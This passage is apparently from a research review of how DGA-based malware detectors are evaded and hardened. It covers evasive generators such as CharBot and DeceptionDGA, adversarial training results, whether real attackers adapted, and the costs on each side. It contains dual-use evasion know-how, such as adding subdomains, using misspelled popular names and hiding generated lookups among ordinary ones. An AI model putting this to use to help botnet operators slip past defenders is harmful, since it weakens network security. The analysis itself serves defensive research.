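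The accidental cues are a much more likely explanation. DeceptionDGA's names come without endings, so the 2020 researchers attached one to each at random. The resulting names had about one dot each, while the legitimate names had several. The legitimate names were also very repetitive. About 35 million different names in one month's university recording share roughly 125,000 valid registered parts, an average of 280 names for each. A network that has learned one registered part can recognise other names that contain it. The defender can therefore catch more generated names by lowering the threshold a long way before false alarms reach 1%.

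None of the three studies tests this explanation directly. If it is right, both sides used misleading data, because testing against lists of popular websites understated how well detectors work and testing against raw failed lookups overstated it. A detector that reads whole names would probably still catch CharBot and DeceptionDGA as published, because their names are not structured like legitimate failed lookups. But an operator who knew this could add a subdomain. The defender would then have to rely on the registered part of the name, from which the restricted network caught only about a quarter of DeceptionDGA's names. The 2024 tests left out CharBot, so these studies don't show how well the restricted network would detect it.

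In *Down to earth! Guidelines for DGA-based Malware Detection*, Cebere, Flueren and colleagues (2024) checked 38 detection papers against nine common assumptions about experiments and deployment, and concluded that most of the approaches rest on a "fragile basis". Plohmann, whose archive supplied the generated names for all three Aachen studies, was a co-author.

### Evidence beyond the name

An operator can choose any spelling for a domain name, but the name must eventually lead to a working server. Sivaguru, Peck and colleagues tried to use this constraint in *Inline Detection of DGA Domains Using Side Information* (2020). Several of them had also worked on CharBot, the attack they were trying to defend against.

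Sivaguru and colleagues' detector works on successful lookups. The DNS server finds the address for a name but withholds it from the user's machine until the detector has judged both the name and the answer. The detector uses nine properties of the query and its answer, including how many addresses the name has, how many countries and networks they belong to, and how long other machines may store the answer. Half of the generated names allowed storage for no more than 15 minutes, compared with an hour for legitimate names. The researchers left out registration records, which take too long to fetch, and anything that requires a history of traffic.

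The training data were 600,000 generated and 600,000 legitimate names from real traffic, excluding malware families that build names from word lists. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a random forest caught 16.2% of ordinary generated names using the side information alone, 97.4% using the name alone and 99.4% using both. The LSTM network caught 98.8% using the name, and a forest that combined its score with all the other evidence caught 99.9%.

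The gain against CharBot was larger in relative terms, but most of its names still got through:

| Detector | Evidence | CharBot names caught |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Side information | 1.7% |
| Random forest | Name | 3.8% |
| Random forest | Both | 20.1% |
| LSTM network | Name | 8.0% |
| LSTM network and random forest | Both | 15.8% |

The forest that used both kinds of evidence caught far more than the other two combined. A slightly odd name on a slightly odd server is apparently much more suspicious than either alone. But the best detector still missed four in five of CharBot's names.

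Even the 20% is uncertain, because Sivaguru and colleagues knew of no malware that used CharBot and so had no real servers to examine. Instead, they gave each CharBot name the DNS answer of a randomly chosen generated name from real traffic. This assumes that an operator careful enough to disguise the names would host the control server the same way other operators do. Some of those answers may also have come from researchers' sinkholes, which would be easier to recognise than a criminal's server.

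The labels are also a problem, because Sivaguru and colleagues treated any name in DGArchive as generated. In a separate test on one day of traffic, about 1.16 million lookups matched the archive, but 97% of those were for names also on the Alexa list. Many were probably ordinary websites whose names a generator had happened to produce. Still, the test suggests that side information reduces alarms. The LSTM network flagged 3.4 million lookups from the name alone, while the forest with side information flagged 1.9 million and found almost as many of the names in DGArchive.

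Side information is harder to fake than a name, but some of it can be faked without much difficulty. An operator chooses how long other machines may store an answer, and can rent servers in several countries. *MANTIS* (2025), which describes a detector that finds malicious domains through the disreputable hosting they share, cites earlier work in which changing a domain's registration details did little to evade detection, but changing its connections to other domains or its apparent popularity worked. The MANTIS detector became less accurate as attackers altered more domains, and training it on altered examples recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy.

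Some defenders cannot use this evidence. Lee, Jung and Jeong (2026) argue in *DRIFT* that side information is often unreliable, incomplete or unavailable, and build a detector that uses only the domain name. The properties of a DNS answer are also missing when a lookup fails, since an unregistered name has no address. A detector that monitors failed lookups has to rely on their number and timing, and on which machines make them.

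### Training on attacks

The third defence is adversarial training, in which a detector learns from examples made to fool it. In its usual form the defender looks for network weights w that make the following quantity small, averaged over the training names x:

max over permitted changes δ of L(w, x + δ)

L measures how wrong the network's answer is, and the maximum is the largest error an attacker can cause by altering that name. In practice, the defender attacks the current network, adds the altered names that it misclassifies to the next batch of training data with the correct label, updates the weights, and repeats.

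Anderson and colleagues tried a simpler version in 2016, adding DeepDGA's output to the training data. They trained a random forest on nine malware families, with and without 10,000 DeepDGA names, to see whether the names would help it recognise a tenth family it had never seen. At a false alarm rate of 1%, detection rose by four percentage points for three families (simda, kraken_v2 and pykspa) and by one for Cryptolocker. It fell by two points for dircrypt and three for lockyv2, and did not change for the other four. Anderson and colleagues report average detection rates of 0.68 before and 0.70 after, but the ten rows of their table average 0.82 and 0.83, a gain of less than one percentage point.

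The 2024 study by Drichel and colleagues was much more thorough. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector, following the principle from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. They also put no limit on how much the attacker could change a domain name, whereas most work on fooling image classifiers limits changes because a person might notice them.

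Attacks from image recognition calculate which small change to the input would most increase the network's error. They do not transfer directly to domain names, because a letter cannot change by a small amount. But the network represents each character as a row of numbers, and these can change by any amount. Drichel and colleagues ran five attacks on these numbers and then rounded the results to the nearest valid characters. They rounded in six ways, combining three measures of distance with two ways of choosing the length of the name, which made 30 attacks in all. The other two attacks change characters directly. HotFlip searches for the most damaging character swaps, and a version of MaskDGA attacks the detector itself instead of a substitute.

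Before hardening, the network's average miss rate was about 86%, and 19 of the 32 attacks got nearly every name through. Drichel and colleagues then hardened the network in three ways. Training on the altered names lowered the average to about 56%, training on the altered numbers lowered it to about 62%, and alternating between the two lowered it to about 52%. After the alternating training, the network caught more than half of the names from each of 16 attacks, although three of those had barely worked before hardening. It still missed more than 90% of the names from each of four other attacks.

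These averages come from the first of five training runs. The first two runs left the network vulnerable to a group of attacks that it resisted much better after the other three. Drichel and colleagues therefore advise defenders to attack a hardened detector again before using it.

### How far the protection extends

A defender can't train on attacks that nobody has invented yet. Drichel and colleagues approximated this situation by leaving one group of attacks out of the training and then testing the network on that group. The results were most encouraging for an attack that looks for the smallest change that will fool the network. The ordinary detector missed between 89% and 98% of the names from three versions of this attack. After hardening on the other attacks alone, the network missed between 24% and 33%, about as few as when the training included this attack. HotFlip was at the other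 extreme, and the network missed 99% of its names when the training left it out and 96% when the training included it.

The attack names exposed two more accidental cues. Hyphens were almost absent from the generated names in DGArchive, and very long registered parts were rare in all the training data, so the attacks had used both heavily. Drichel and colleagues built a crude generator around each cue that needs no access to the detector. They also tested four sets of names that other researchers had produced without such access, including names from KhaosDGA, another generator built from a generative adversarial network. The table shows the share of names missed for most of these. The first two rows are averages over five runs, and the others come from the first run.

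| Attack | Access to the detector | Ordinary detector | Hardened detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many hyphens | None | 99.9% | 40.0% |
| Unusually long names | None | 96.0% | 2.4% |
| HotFlip | Full | About 100% | 96% |
| MaskDGA, aimed at this detector | Full | 99% | 77% |
| MaskDGA, names from its authors | None | 78% | 48% |
| KhaosDGA | None | 79% | 80% |
| DeceptionDGA | None | 74% | 74% |

The network had never trained on the two crude generators, so the first two rows are good evidence that hardening removes cues nobody has listed. But the attacks used in training already produced long, heavily hyphenated names, so these rows don't quite test the network on unknown attacks.

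Results for the original MaskDGA names show a similar dependence. Hardening reduced the miss rate from 78% to 48% when the training included the researchers' own version of MaskDGA, but only to 71% when it did not. Hardening did not help detect names from KhaosDGA and DeceptionDGA, which had no close relative in the training. All 32 attacks start from an ordinary generated name and alter it to cross the network's boundary between malicious and benign names, whereas DeceptionDGA builds new names from the letter statistics of popular websites. Training a network to resist the first kind of attack apparently does little to help it detect the second. A defender could add DeceptionDGA's names to the training data, but when Peck and colleagues did so with a different network, it still caught only about 40% of them at a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

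### The effect on ordinary malware

Drichel and colleagues found that hardening improved their detector at its normal task, although hardening often makes a classifier worse. On the Siemens traffic, the share of ordinary generated names it caught rose from 69.0% to 73.3% at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and from 89.5% to 91.5% at a rate of 1%. They attribute the improvement to regularisation, meaning that the varied attack names stop the network from relying too heavily on peculiarities of its training data.

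Average detection also rose from 75.8% to 80.5% on 27 generators that had entered DGArchive after the training data ended, with higher rates for 21 of them. Just over half of that gain comes from one family, Enviserv, where detection went from 33% to nearly 100%. Without Enviserv, the average gain is 2.3 percentage points. The detector caught fewer than 1 in 200 names from the family Chaes either way.

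A defender therefore has little reason not to harden a detector, even if no attacker ever tries to evade it. But the improvement does not change what the detector can be used for. At the 0.1% setting, the hardened detector still misses more than a quarter of ordinary generated names and raises as many false alarms as before.

### Attackers with full knowledge

Drichel and colleagues argue, in response to the high miss rates that remain, that few attackers have full access and that an unlimited attack should eventually produce names that really resemble legitimate ones. They also found that, after hardening, the names that evaded detection had become similar to legitimate ones in length and in how often each character occurred.

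The reply is partly convincing. An attack that can rewrite a whole name may well produce one that looks legitimate, and defenders should not count that as a flaw in the network. But two sets of names can have similar lengths and letter frequencies and still be distinguishable. The reply also fits HotFlip poorly, since HotFlip swaps individual characters in a name from an ordinary generator. The training examples had between one and ten swaps. A long random string with a few characters changed is still mostly random, and a better detector should be able to catch it.

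The reply is also in some tension with the study's starting principle that a detector should withstand an attacker who knows everything. Under that principle, it doesn't help much that such an attacker is unlikely. It would be fairer to treat the 32 attacks as a stress test, which shows where a network is weak but not how often criminals would succeed.

The reply does not cover DeceptionDGA or KhaosDGA, because their creators had no access to this detector. For these two, the advice to weigh many lookups together is a better answer, since a detector that catches a quarter of DeceptionDGA's names could still expose a bot that tries hundreds of them.

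### Hardening work in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on detectors of generated names has focused more on drift than on deliberate evasion. The detector that Lee and colleagues built processes each name both as single characters and as larger fragments of words. They first train it without labels on three tasks: filling in hidden pieces of a name, working out where a piece belongs, and recognising whether the pieces are in order. They want it to learn how names are built in general, so that it depends less on the patterns of particular malware families. That might also help against evasive generators. But the legitimate names they use come from lists of popular websites, the kind of data that the Aachen group has criticised since 2020.

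Researchers who study malware files have tested hardening against evasion more directly. *REPLICANT* (2026) compares training attacks from a program that learns a general strategy for altering malware with those from a method that works out the best changes for each file separately. The program produced more varied attacks, and detectors hardened on them held up better against an attacker absent from their training. This agrees with the Aachen result that protection extends mainly to attacks resembling those used in training. Unlike the Aachen group, the researchers found that hardening at first made the detectors worse at their ordinary task.

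*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) examines detectors that adjust to new malware over time. An unhardened detector failed against every attack sample in every month of the test. Hardened versions resisted attacks of about the strength they had trained on, but were much less effective against stronger attacks. Drichel and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem by randomly varying the strength of their training attacks.

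## The view that attackers had little reason to take part

The third reading of the contest starts from the fact that researchers built every evasive generator described so far and ran every attack that the hardened detectors faced. Peck and colleagues published CharBot in 2019, and any malware author could have copied it, yet most seem to have kept generators whose domain names the detectors already caught. If so, the contest took place mostly in research papers, and the miss rates measured in the laboratory show only what attackers could have done.

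### The generators that malware authors wrote

DGArchive holds a long record of the domain-generation algorithms that malware authors chose. Plohmann sorted 40 of its families by type in 2015, a year before the first neural detector appeared, and Lee and colleagues sorted 148 for their 2026 study. Lee and colleagues used only two categories, so this table lists Plohmann's hash and permutation families as character-based.

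| How the generator builds names | 2015 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| From characters | 37 (34 arithmetic, 2 hash, 1 permutation) | 133 |
| From words | 3 | 15 |
| Share built from words | 7.5% | 10.1% |

The archive grew from 8 families at the end of 2014 to 43 families and variants a year later. *First Step Towards EXPLAINable DGA Multiclass Classification* (2021) reports 92 generators, and Lee and colleagues had 151 families to choose from. The two columns differ by roughly 108 families, of which 12 (11%) build names from words. Neural detectors were weak against word lists from the start, so that share should have risen further if the detectors had put malware authors under much pressure.

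The table cannot rule out every evasive design, because domain names built from characters are not necessarily easy to detect. CharBot, for example, replaces characters in real domain names, and a count with only two categories would probably place it among the character-based families.

The count also reflects what malware authors have written over the years more than what they use now. A generator seeded with the date keeps adding names to DGArchive after the last infected machine is gone. Lee and colleagues count 58 families with names valid in 2017, 81 by the end of 2023 and 148 by the end of 2024. The last jump is odd because 2024 added only about 18 million new names to their dataset, compared with 17 million the year before. A change in how the archive records or dates its families would explain the jump better than 67 new families in one year.

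In *A Lustrum of Malware Network Communication* (2017), Lever, Kotzias and colleagues gathered the DNS lookups of 26.8 million malware samples from January 2011 to August 2015. Each sample ran for up to five minutes in a sandbox, an isolated system that records a program's behaviour. Generators in DGArchive produced at least 44% of the 6.8 million domain names that the samples looked up. Plohmann's three word-list families, Suppobox, Matsnu and Gozi, supplied only 2.4% of those generated names.

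That percentage depends heavily on one family, Virut, which generated 82% of the names. Without Virut, the word-list share rises to 13%, nearly all of it from Suppobox. These figures count distinct names, not infected machines, so a family that tries many names counts for more than one that finds its operator quickly. Lee and colleagues describe word-based names as relatively infrequent in real traffic. Still, some malware authors regularly used word lists before anyone trained a neural network to detect generated names.

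### How much the absence of known cases can show

The most direct evidence is that, as of 2020, Sivaguru and colleagues knew of no malware that used CharBot. The claim that malware authors never designed a generator to evade a neural detector rests on a lack of reported cases, which is weaker evidence than a thorough search that found none.

Lee and colleagues do write that new families "designed for detection evasion" keep emerging. Their examples include pronounceable names such as `vutotoid` and hyphenated ones such as `osizi-deguq`. These names, mostly from the Gazavat family, lie close to legitimate names in their model. But the look of a name is not enough to establish its author's intent. In 2015 Plohmann had already shown names from the Simda family, such as `lyryxen.com` and `vocyquc.com`, that alternate consonants and vowels in much the same way.

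An evasive generator might also have escaped notice. Analysts would still get samples of the malware from spam, infected machines and antivirus companies, but they would have to realise that a sample contained a generator. Plohmann looked for new generators in the domain lookups from 1.2 million sandbox runs. He removed names on the Alexa list and scored the rest on their letter sequences, apparent randomness and length, and on whether the lookup failed. A generator that imitated legitimate names would score low on everything except failed lookups. Plohmann also drew on other analysts' reports, which reduces but does not remove the bias against finding such generators.

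The Hancitor malware shows how long a domain generator can go unrecognised. According to Infoblox (2024), in *RDGAs: The Next Chapter in Domain Generation Algorithms*, Hancitor spread through large spam campaigns for most of a decade, and its operators generated all of its control domain names, including `patiennerrhe.com`. They ran the generator themselves and put only a few finished names into each sample, so reverse engineering the samples could not recover the generator. Infoblox, which sells DNS security, writes that most people still do not realise the names came from a generator.

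A simple calculation shows how much the silence is worth. Suppose that k malware families used evasive generators and that analysts had a chance r of recognising each one, independently of the others. The chance that none would appear in the record is

(1 − r)ᵏ.

If analysts recognise half of such generators, the chance that five families would all escape notice is 3%. If they recognise one in ten, the chance is 59% for five families and 4% for thirty. The absence of known cases is therefore good evidence against widespread use, but it does little to rule out a handful of careful operators.

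### What attackers do to other detectors

Attackers seem to behave similarly towards other systems that use machine learning. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for real cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and failures involving AI. They found no incident in which anyone had used gradients or an "adversarial example", an input built to fool a model. Attackers can use a gradient to work out which small change to an input would most increase a model's error. Hyrum Anderson had also led the work on DeepDGA.

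The researchers also examined a security company's deep-learning detector for phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small number of the others, the researchers found tricks that phishers had used for decades. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector, the teams that finished first and third relied only on their knowledge of the field.

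Two other papers make similar points. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases, mostly from a public list kept by the research organisation MITRE. Among the problems it identifies are that academics carried out some of the attacks without malice and that some attacks would not have achieved a real attacker's goals. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which covers network intrusion detectors, repeats the observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. However, Apruzzese and colleagues qualify their own title by ending with the question of whether real attackers compute gradients and answering, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

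This literature gives a good reason to discount the attacks of Drichel and colleagues, which need full access to the detector, and probably MaskDGA, which needs a substitute detector. It does not explain the absence of CharBot. *A No-Defense Defense* describes the most practical attacks as blind changes that need no knowledge of the model or chance to query it. CharBot, which replaces two characters of a domain name at random, fits that description exactly. It also fits what people from industry told Apruzzese and colleagues, that "real attackers guess".

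The phishing study counts somewhat against the third reading, because it shows criminals getting past a neural detector by simple means, though perhaps unintentionally. One likely difference between phishing and domain generation is that a phisher loses the visitor when a browser blocks the page, and can open the page to check whether it is blocked. A botnet operator who uses generated domains has hundreds of other names to fall back on and seldom learns why a bot stopped making contact.

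### Why many possible attacks never happen

Most internet users come to no harm in a given year, even though security experts often assume that an attacker will find the weakest point in any defence. Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* that someone who attacks millions of people needs a method that pays on average, not just one that works on some of them. Knowing the name of a person's dog may occasionally open a bank account, for example, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts would yield.

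*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* adds that any attack requiring effort for each victim will reach only a tiny fraction of users, because few are worth the effort.

An evasive generator has a different cost structure from the dog's name. The author writes it once, and it then runs on every infected machine at no extra effort. The operator's gain from switching is roughly

gain = N × s × d × v,

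where N is the number of infected machines, s is the share on networks that act on such a detector, d is the share of those machines that the new generator would save, and v is what one machine earns. Suppose a botnet has 100,000 machines that earn a dollar each, and evasion would save half of those at risk. If 1% of the machines are on protected networks, the gain is $500. If 30% are, it is $15,000.

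The economic argument depends mostly on how much operators expected to gain. CharBot is so simple that the work of adopting it would have deterred few operators, so they would have ignored it only if they expected almost no benefit. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) argue that the large fixed cost of developing an exploit, code that takes advantage of a software flaw, leads attackers to delay new ones. They compare their model with data from two million attack signatures. Rewriting a domain generator takes much less work than developing an exploit, so the comparison supports the economic argument only if the benefit was also very small.

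### How much pressure detectors put on operators

There is evidence that operators faced little pressure before 2016. Lever and colleagues studied Necurs samples that looked up more than 110,000 generated names, only one of which was active. They infer that defenders left Necurs alone, so it could keep using the same name. Their sandbox runs may understate the activity, because Plohmann found 295 registered names among the 3.6 million on Necurs's lists. However, researchers may have registered some of these for sinkholes.

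The broader figures support the inference better than the Necurs case does. Nearly 303,000 malware domains were active at least two weeks before analysts ran the samples that used them. Public blocklists added malicious domains months after signs of them first appeared in a large internet provider's DNS records. An operator who changed names every few weeks could stay ahead of such lists without disguising anything.

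These data end in August 2015, so they cannot show how many networks later used neural detectors. Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez write in 2026 of the "widespread adoption" of detection by machine learning. Apruzzese and colleagues report that security practitioners have not made defences against adversarial attacks a priority, but a company can run a detector without hardening it. A detector matters to a malware operator only if the network blocks a connection or cleans an infected machine because of it. Judging by its 12,000 false alarms a day, few companies would let a string-only detector block names automatically.

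Detectors may also have worked less well in practice than in the papers. Cebere and colleagues checked the assumptions behind published approaches, including some about deployment, and judged that most of the approaches rest on a fragile basis. According to Lee and colleagues, one weakness Cebere's team identified is that most studies randomly split names from a single period into training and test sets, so the detector is never tested on names from a later period, as it would be on a real network. A company that installed such a detector would probably get less protection than the published accuracy suggested, and attackers would have had even less reason to respond.

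### Other reasons for keeping a simple generator

Some malware uses its generator only as a fallback, so a detector that catches the generated names does little damage. Plohmann and colleagues write that early generators were backups, while several newer botnets relied on them as their main channel. The fallback explanation fits only about 12 of the 40 families in their figures. Those families had several ways to reach their operators and almost always tried the generator last. The other 28 had no other method in practice, though five of them contained fixed domain names that they hardly used. Defenders could therefore do considerable damage to these 28 families by catching their generated names.

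A short arithmetic routine is also easy to write and hard to get wrong. Plohmann's reconstruction of one generator from the Pushdo family takes seven lines of code, not counting the formula for random numbers. Even a mistake does no harm if the operator's copy contains the same mistake, which could explain why seven families kept leaving out a letter of the alphabet. The idea that malware authors valued this simplicity is an inference, although the simplicity itself is documented.

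The size of the name list alone would not have stopped anyone from using CharBot. By Peck and colleagues' formula, a list of 100 popular names of 16 characters, which takes up less than two kilobytes, would yield about 18 million misspellings. But a short list leads to repeats sooner, and Patsakis and Casino (2019), in *Exploiting Statistical and Structural Features for the Detection of Domain Generation Algorithms*, use repeated words to detect malware that joins words into domain names. If a generator draws on n words, an infected machine will probably repeat one after about √n names, just as two people in a surprisingly small group are likely to share a birthday (the "birthday problem"). A dictionary of 10,000 words would produce a repeat after about 100 names, and one of 400 words after about 20.

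Patsakis and Casino collect each machine's failed lookups, split the names into words and raise an alarm when a word recurs too often. Their method needs no training data. It could also work against CharBot if CharBot used a short list of popular names, though the defender would have to look for near matches because each misspelling is different. An analyst who opened the malware sample could also read the list. Defenders can therefore use a built-in list against the attacker, but there is no evidence that malware authors avoided lists for this reason.

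Word lists also cause a problem for operators, because other people already own many of the resulting names. Plohmann found 9,646 names that people had registered before the malware appeared, and 90% of these came from the three word-list families. In the largest of the three, 8,434 of the 11,338 registered names predated the malware. The operator cannot use such names, and bots that try them will contact unrelated websites. But the overlap protects the operator to some extent, since a defender who blocks the whole list will block real businesses.

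### Seizure as the greater threat

Operators had good reason to worry more about losing their domain names than about detection. A detector exposes infected machines on one network, while a defender who registers all the upcoming names can take over the entire botnet. Plohmann found that 115,079 of the 18.5 million names in his registration data, or 0.62%, had been registered at some point. Takedowns of three botnets, Bamital, Cryptolocker and Gameover, accounted for 73% of these registrations. Excluding those takedowns and the names that already had owners leaves about 22,000 registrations, or 1 in 840 of all the names, and some of those belonged to researchers' sinkholes.

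The people behind the takedown of Gameover registered 72,713 of its domain names, and Plohmann concluded that they had killed the botnet completely. More evasive names would not have helped its operator, because anyone who had recovered the generator could compute them just as easily. Plohmann also observed that defenders often registered names for sinkholes earlier than other buyers registered theirs.

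The seizures are documented, but the operators' fear of them is an inference. Many generators lacked precautions against seizure or blocking, which suggests that their operators did not worry much about either. In 16 of the 40 families, the list of domains did not depend on the date, so a defender who computed it once could block or seize the names indefinitely. Only two families, Torpig and Bedep, used seeds that nobody could predict. Most families used only a few domain endings, which limited the number of registries that a defender had to persuade.

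### Reused code and missing feedback

Old code may have survived because it still worked. Many of the generators that Plohmann studied use standard random-number routines, with constants from textbooks or from Microsoft's programming tools. Lever and colleagues found Virut still very active after a takedown in 2014, and found working variants of Mydoom, a worm that spreads by email, eleven years after it first appeared. But an author under pressure would have had to replace the code, so reuse is better understood as a result of low pressure than as a separate reason for keeping simple generators.

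Attackers may not have noticed whatever pressure there was, because they got little feedback. Apruzzese and colleagues note that users, and therefore attackers, cannot see some machine-learning systems at all. Facebook's spam detection, one of their examples, passes content through several layers that use different methods, and the result is not immediate. A botnet operator knows even less. When a bot stops calling, a detector may be the cause, but the computer's owner may also have switched it off, reinstalled the system or bought antivirus software. An operator who cannot tell these causes apart has no particular reason to suspect the domain names.

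This explanation is an inference, and it has a gap, because an operator could privately test names against a detector built from a published design, as Sidi and colleagues did with their substitute models. The test would show whether such a detector could catch the names, but not whether any victim's network was using one, which the operator needs to know before deciding that the work is worthwhile.

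### Whether word lists were a response to detectors

Word-list generators are the best evidence that attackers did take part. Patsakis and Casino state that some malware authors turned to dictionary words to counter detectors that look for unusual letter patterns. Dictionary words make generated names resemble legitimate ones, since more than two-thirds of the most popular domain names contain at least one English word and about a third consist entirely of them. Word-list names also evaded the neural detector of Woodbridge and colleagues, a type of detector that did not yet exist when the first word-list families appeared.

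The early word lists could not have been a response to neural detectors, because they appeared first. Plohmann's slides cite a 2013 conference paper on Suppobox and a July 2015 report on Matsnu, and his archive included all three word-list families by the end of 2015. Woodbridge and colleagues published their neural detector in 2016.

Older detectors are a more plausible cause. Yadav and colleagues proposed looking for unusual letter frequencies in 2010, and Antonakakis and colleagues presented Pleiades in August 2012. An author who followed this research could have switched to words in response, although Suppobox may be older than the first public analysis of it. The dates also fit another possible motive, which is to fool people such as a network administrator reading a log, who would find `termacceptyear.com` much less suspicious than a string of random letters.

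Even if the early word lists were a response to statistical detectors, few malware authors copied them. Anyone who read the 2016 paper could see that neural detectors were weak against word lists, but ten years later about nine in ten families in DGArchive still built their names from characters. Some operators may have decided it was easier to switch from generated names to other control channels. That would also be a response to defenders, but comparing generators cannot reveal it.

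## What evasion and retraining each cost

Whether evasion costs less than detection depends on which costs are counted. Peck and colleagues define the cost of an evasive name as the number of characters an attacker must insert, delete or replace in a legitimate name to produce it, or as infinite if the name is already registered. This measures how conspicuous the name is, since each edit makes detection more likely. It leaves out time, money and skill, which determine how many rounds of evasion and retraining an attacker or defender can sustain.

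### What an operator pays

CharBot, which misspells the names of popular websites, is a small program. Peck and colleagues wrote it in 17,983 bytes of Python, and its list of 10,000 names adds 145,008 bytes, for a total of 162,991. DeepDGA, the neural network trained against a detector, is at least 6,539,192 bytes, about 40 times as large. Peck and colleagues conclude that file size would not stop anyone from using CharBot. They add that malware could download the list instead of including it, although the download would give defenders something else to look for.

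Anderson and colleagues also had to train DeepDGA. They pre-trained it for about 14 hours on one graphics card, in 300 passes of 256,000 names each. Each round of training against the detector then took about seven minutes, and the names stopped getting harder to detect after three rounds, so these rounds added only about 21 minutes. If the card rented for a dollar an hour, the whole job would cost less than $15. Skill was probably scarcer than computing time, since Anderson and colleagues write that this kind of training takes "substantial art".

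An evasive generator has to be designed only once, and later operators can avoid most of that work by copying published work. Each time operators change generators, they have to send the new one to the infected machines, and can reach only those still in contact. Any machine that misses the update keeps trying the old names, so the operator has to keep registering some of those as well. The operator also has to keep registering new names, but evasive ones are about as easy to get as ordinary ones. Even for DeceptionDGA, which had the fewest available names of the three generators that Peck and colleagues checked, 494 of 500 were available.

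Neither paper gives a price for updates or registrations. But operators who use generated names already pay for registrations, and many already send updates. Switching to something like CharBot therefore adds roughly a few days of programming and one update.

### What a defender pays

Lee and colleagues list three burdens of retraining: noticing promptly that the names have changed, getting correct labels for the new ones, and having a good model to start from. The change is hard to notice because a missed name triggers no alert, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a captured malware sample or an infected machine that someone found by other means.

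Most labels come from reverse engineering. When Drichel and colleagues used DGArchive, it held 136 million names from 111 generators. Once an analyst has recovered a generator, producing more examples takes almost no effort, but a defender can then also block its future names without retraining. Retraining is mainly useful when the seed is unknown or the operator changes the generator.

The published results give little evidence of how well retrained detectors work when the generator changes. Peck and colleagues trained detectors on CharBot names for one date and tested them on names for another, but CharBot generated both sets from the same list of 10,000 popular websites. They did not test a retrained detector on a CharBot that uses a different list, although changing the list would be the easiest way for an operator to respond to retraining.

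Legitimate names must also be labelled. For their tests on real traffic, Peck and colleagues accepted a name if it had resolved at least twice, had never failed to resolve, and had been in use for more than 30 days. They had 10 to 12 billion queries a day, but this rule can't label a new website legitimate during its first month.

The computing required is modest. Lee and colleagues pre-trained the two halves of their detector for about 24 and 29 hours on one graphics card, then spent about 22 hours training it to separate generated names from legitimate ones. *RAMPAGE* (Pelayo-Benedet, Rodríguez and Gañán, 2025) compared 17 neural detectors and combined seven of them. Each of the seven ran on a single processor core with 1.2 to 1.7 gigabytes of memory, and combining them added about 80 seconds of training.

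| Item | Who pays | Published figure | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| CharBot's code and list | Operator | 162,991 bytes | Once |
| Pre-training DeepDGA | Operator | 14 hours, one graphics card | Once |
| Adjusting DeepDGA to a detector | Operator | 7 minutes | Each round |
| Pre-training the detector of Lee and colleagues | Defender | 53 hours, one graphics card | Once |
| Training it to classify names | Defender | 22 hours, one graphics card | Each round, at most |
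| Generated names for retraining | Defender | 2,000 (MaskDGA) to 100,000 (CharBot) | Each round |

The hours are not directly comparable because the two graphics cards are about ten years apart in age. Still, neither side needs more than a few days on one card, so computing power is unlikely to determine which side wins.

After retraining, the defender has to check the false alarm rate again. A test on 100,000 legitimate names at a rate of 0.1% produces about 100 false alarms, and chance can easily shift that by ten or more. A test of that size can barely detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.13%, which on the Siemens network would mean another 112,000 false alarms a month. Even an accurate detector can have an unusable false alarm rate. Pelayo-Benedet and colleagues' combined detector was 96.7% accurate but flagged 2.9% of legitimate names, or almost 11 million a month at Siemens's volume. The defender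 also has to retest a hardened detector against the attacks, since Drichel and colleagues found that some training runs left detectors vulnerable to some of them.

A security company can spread these costs by sending one retrained model to all its customers. The defender's slowest and most expensive steps are noticing that the model has missed malicious domains and getting the labels to retrain it. Both depend on people finding and analysing malware.

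### Who moves last

An operator can choose a domain generator after reading about the detectors, a defender can retrain the detectors on the names it produces, and the operator can then change the generator. When detectors judge each name separately, the side that moved last usually has the advantage. Peck and colleagues cite the example of MalGAN, a neural network that disguises malware files. Retraining detectors on its output helped only briefly, because its creators could adapt it to evade the retrained detectors almost 100% of the time.

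DeepDGA gained nothing after its third round, but this is weak evidence that such contests stabilise. By then, Anderson and colleagues had frozen most of both networks and retrained only one layer of each, so neither side could adapt much.

In practice, neither side sees the other's moves clearly, and the operator's main advantage is the time between releasing a generator and the defender retraining the detector. That delay helps the operator less if the detector can miss most of the names and still identify the infected machine.

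### From one name to one machine

Suppose a defender flags any machine that causes at least five alerts in a day. If a machine makes n failed lookups and each one independently has a probability p of causing an alert, the chance of flagging it is

P(flagged) = 1 − Σ (n choose i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0 to 4.

The value of p is the detection rate for an infected machine that tries CharBot's names, and the false alarm rate for a clean machine. Peck and colleagues measured a detection rate of 5.58% before retraining and 55.19% afterwards, both at a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

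| Failed lookups in a day | Infected machine flagged, before retraining | Infected machine flagged, after retraining | Clean machine flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 74% | Almost never |
| 20 | 0.4% | 99.9% | Almost never |
| 50 | 14.5% | Almost always | Almost never |
| 100 | 66% | Almost always | Almost never |
| 500 | Almost always | Almost always | 0.02% |

When an infected machine makes 500 lookups, the detector misses 94% of the names but has only about a 1 in 80 million chance of missing the machine. In a network of 10,000 clean machines that each make 500 failed lookups, the rule would wrongly flag about two a day. Retraining makes no noticeable difference at 500 lookups, but at 20 it raises the chance of flagging the infected machine from 0.4% to 99.9%.

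A defender can also catch more infected machines at 20 lookups without retraining, by requiring two alerts instead of five on machines that make few other failed lookups. This flags 31% of infected machines a day and still only about 0.02% of clean ones. Over a week, it would find 92% of the infected machines. But if the 20 generated names are mixed with 480 ordinary failed lookups, the defender has to go back to five alerts, and the chance of flagging the machine is about 2% a day.

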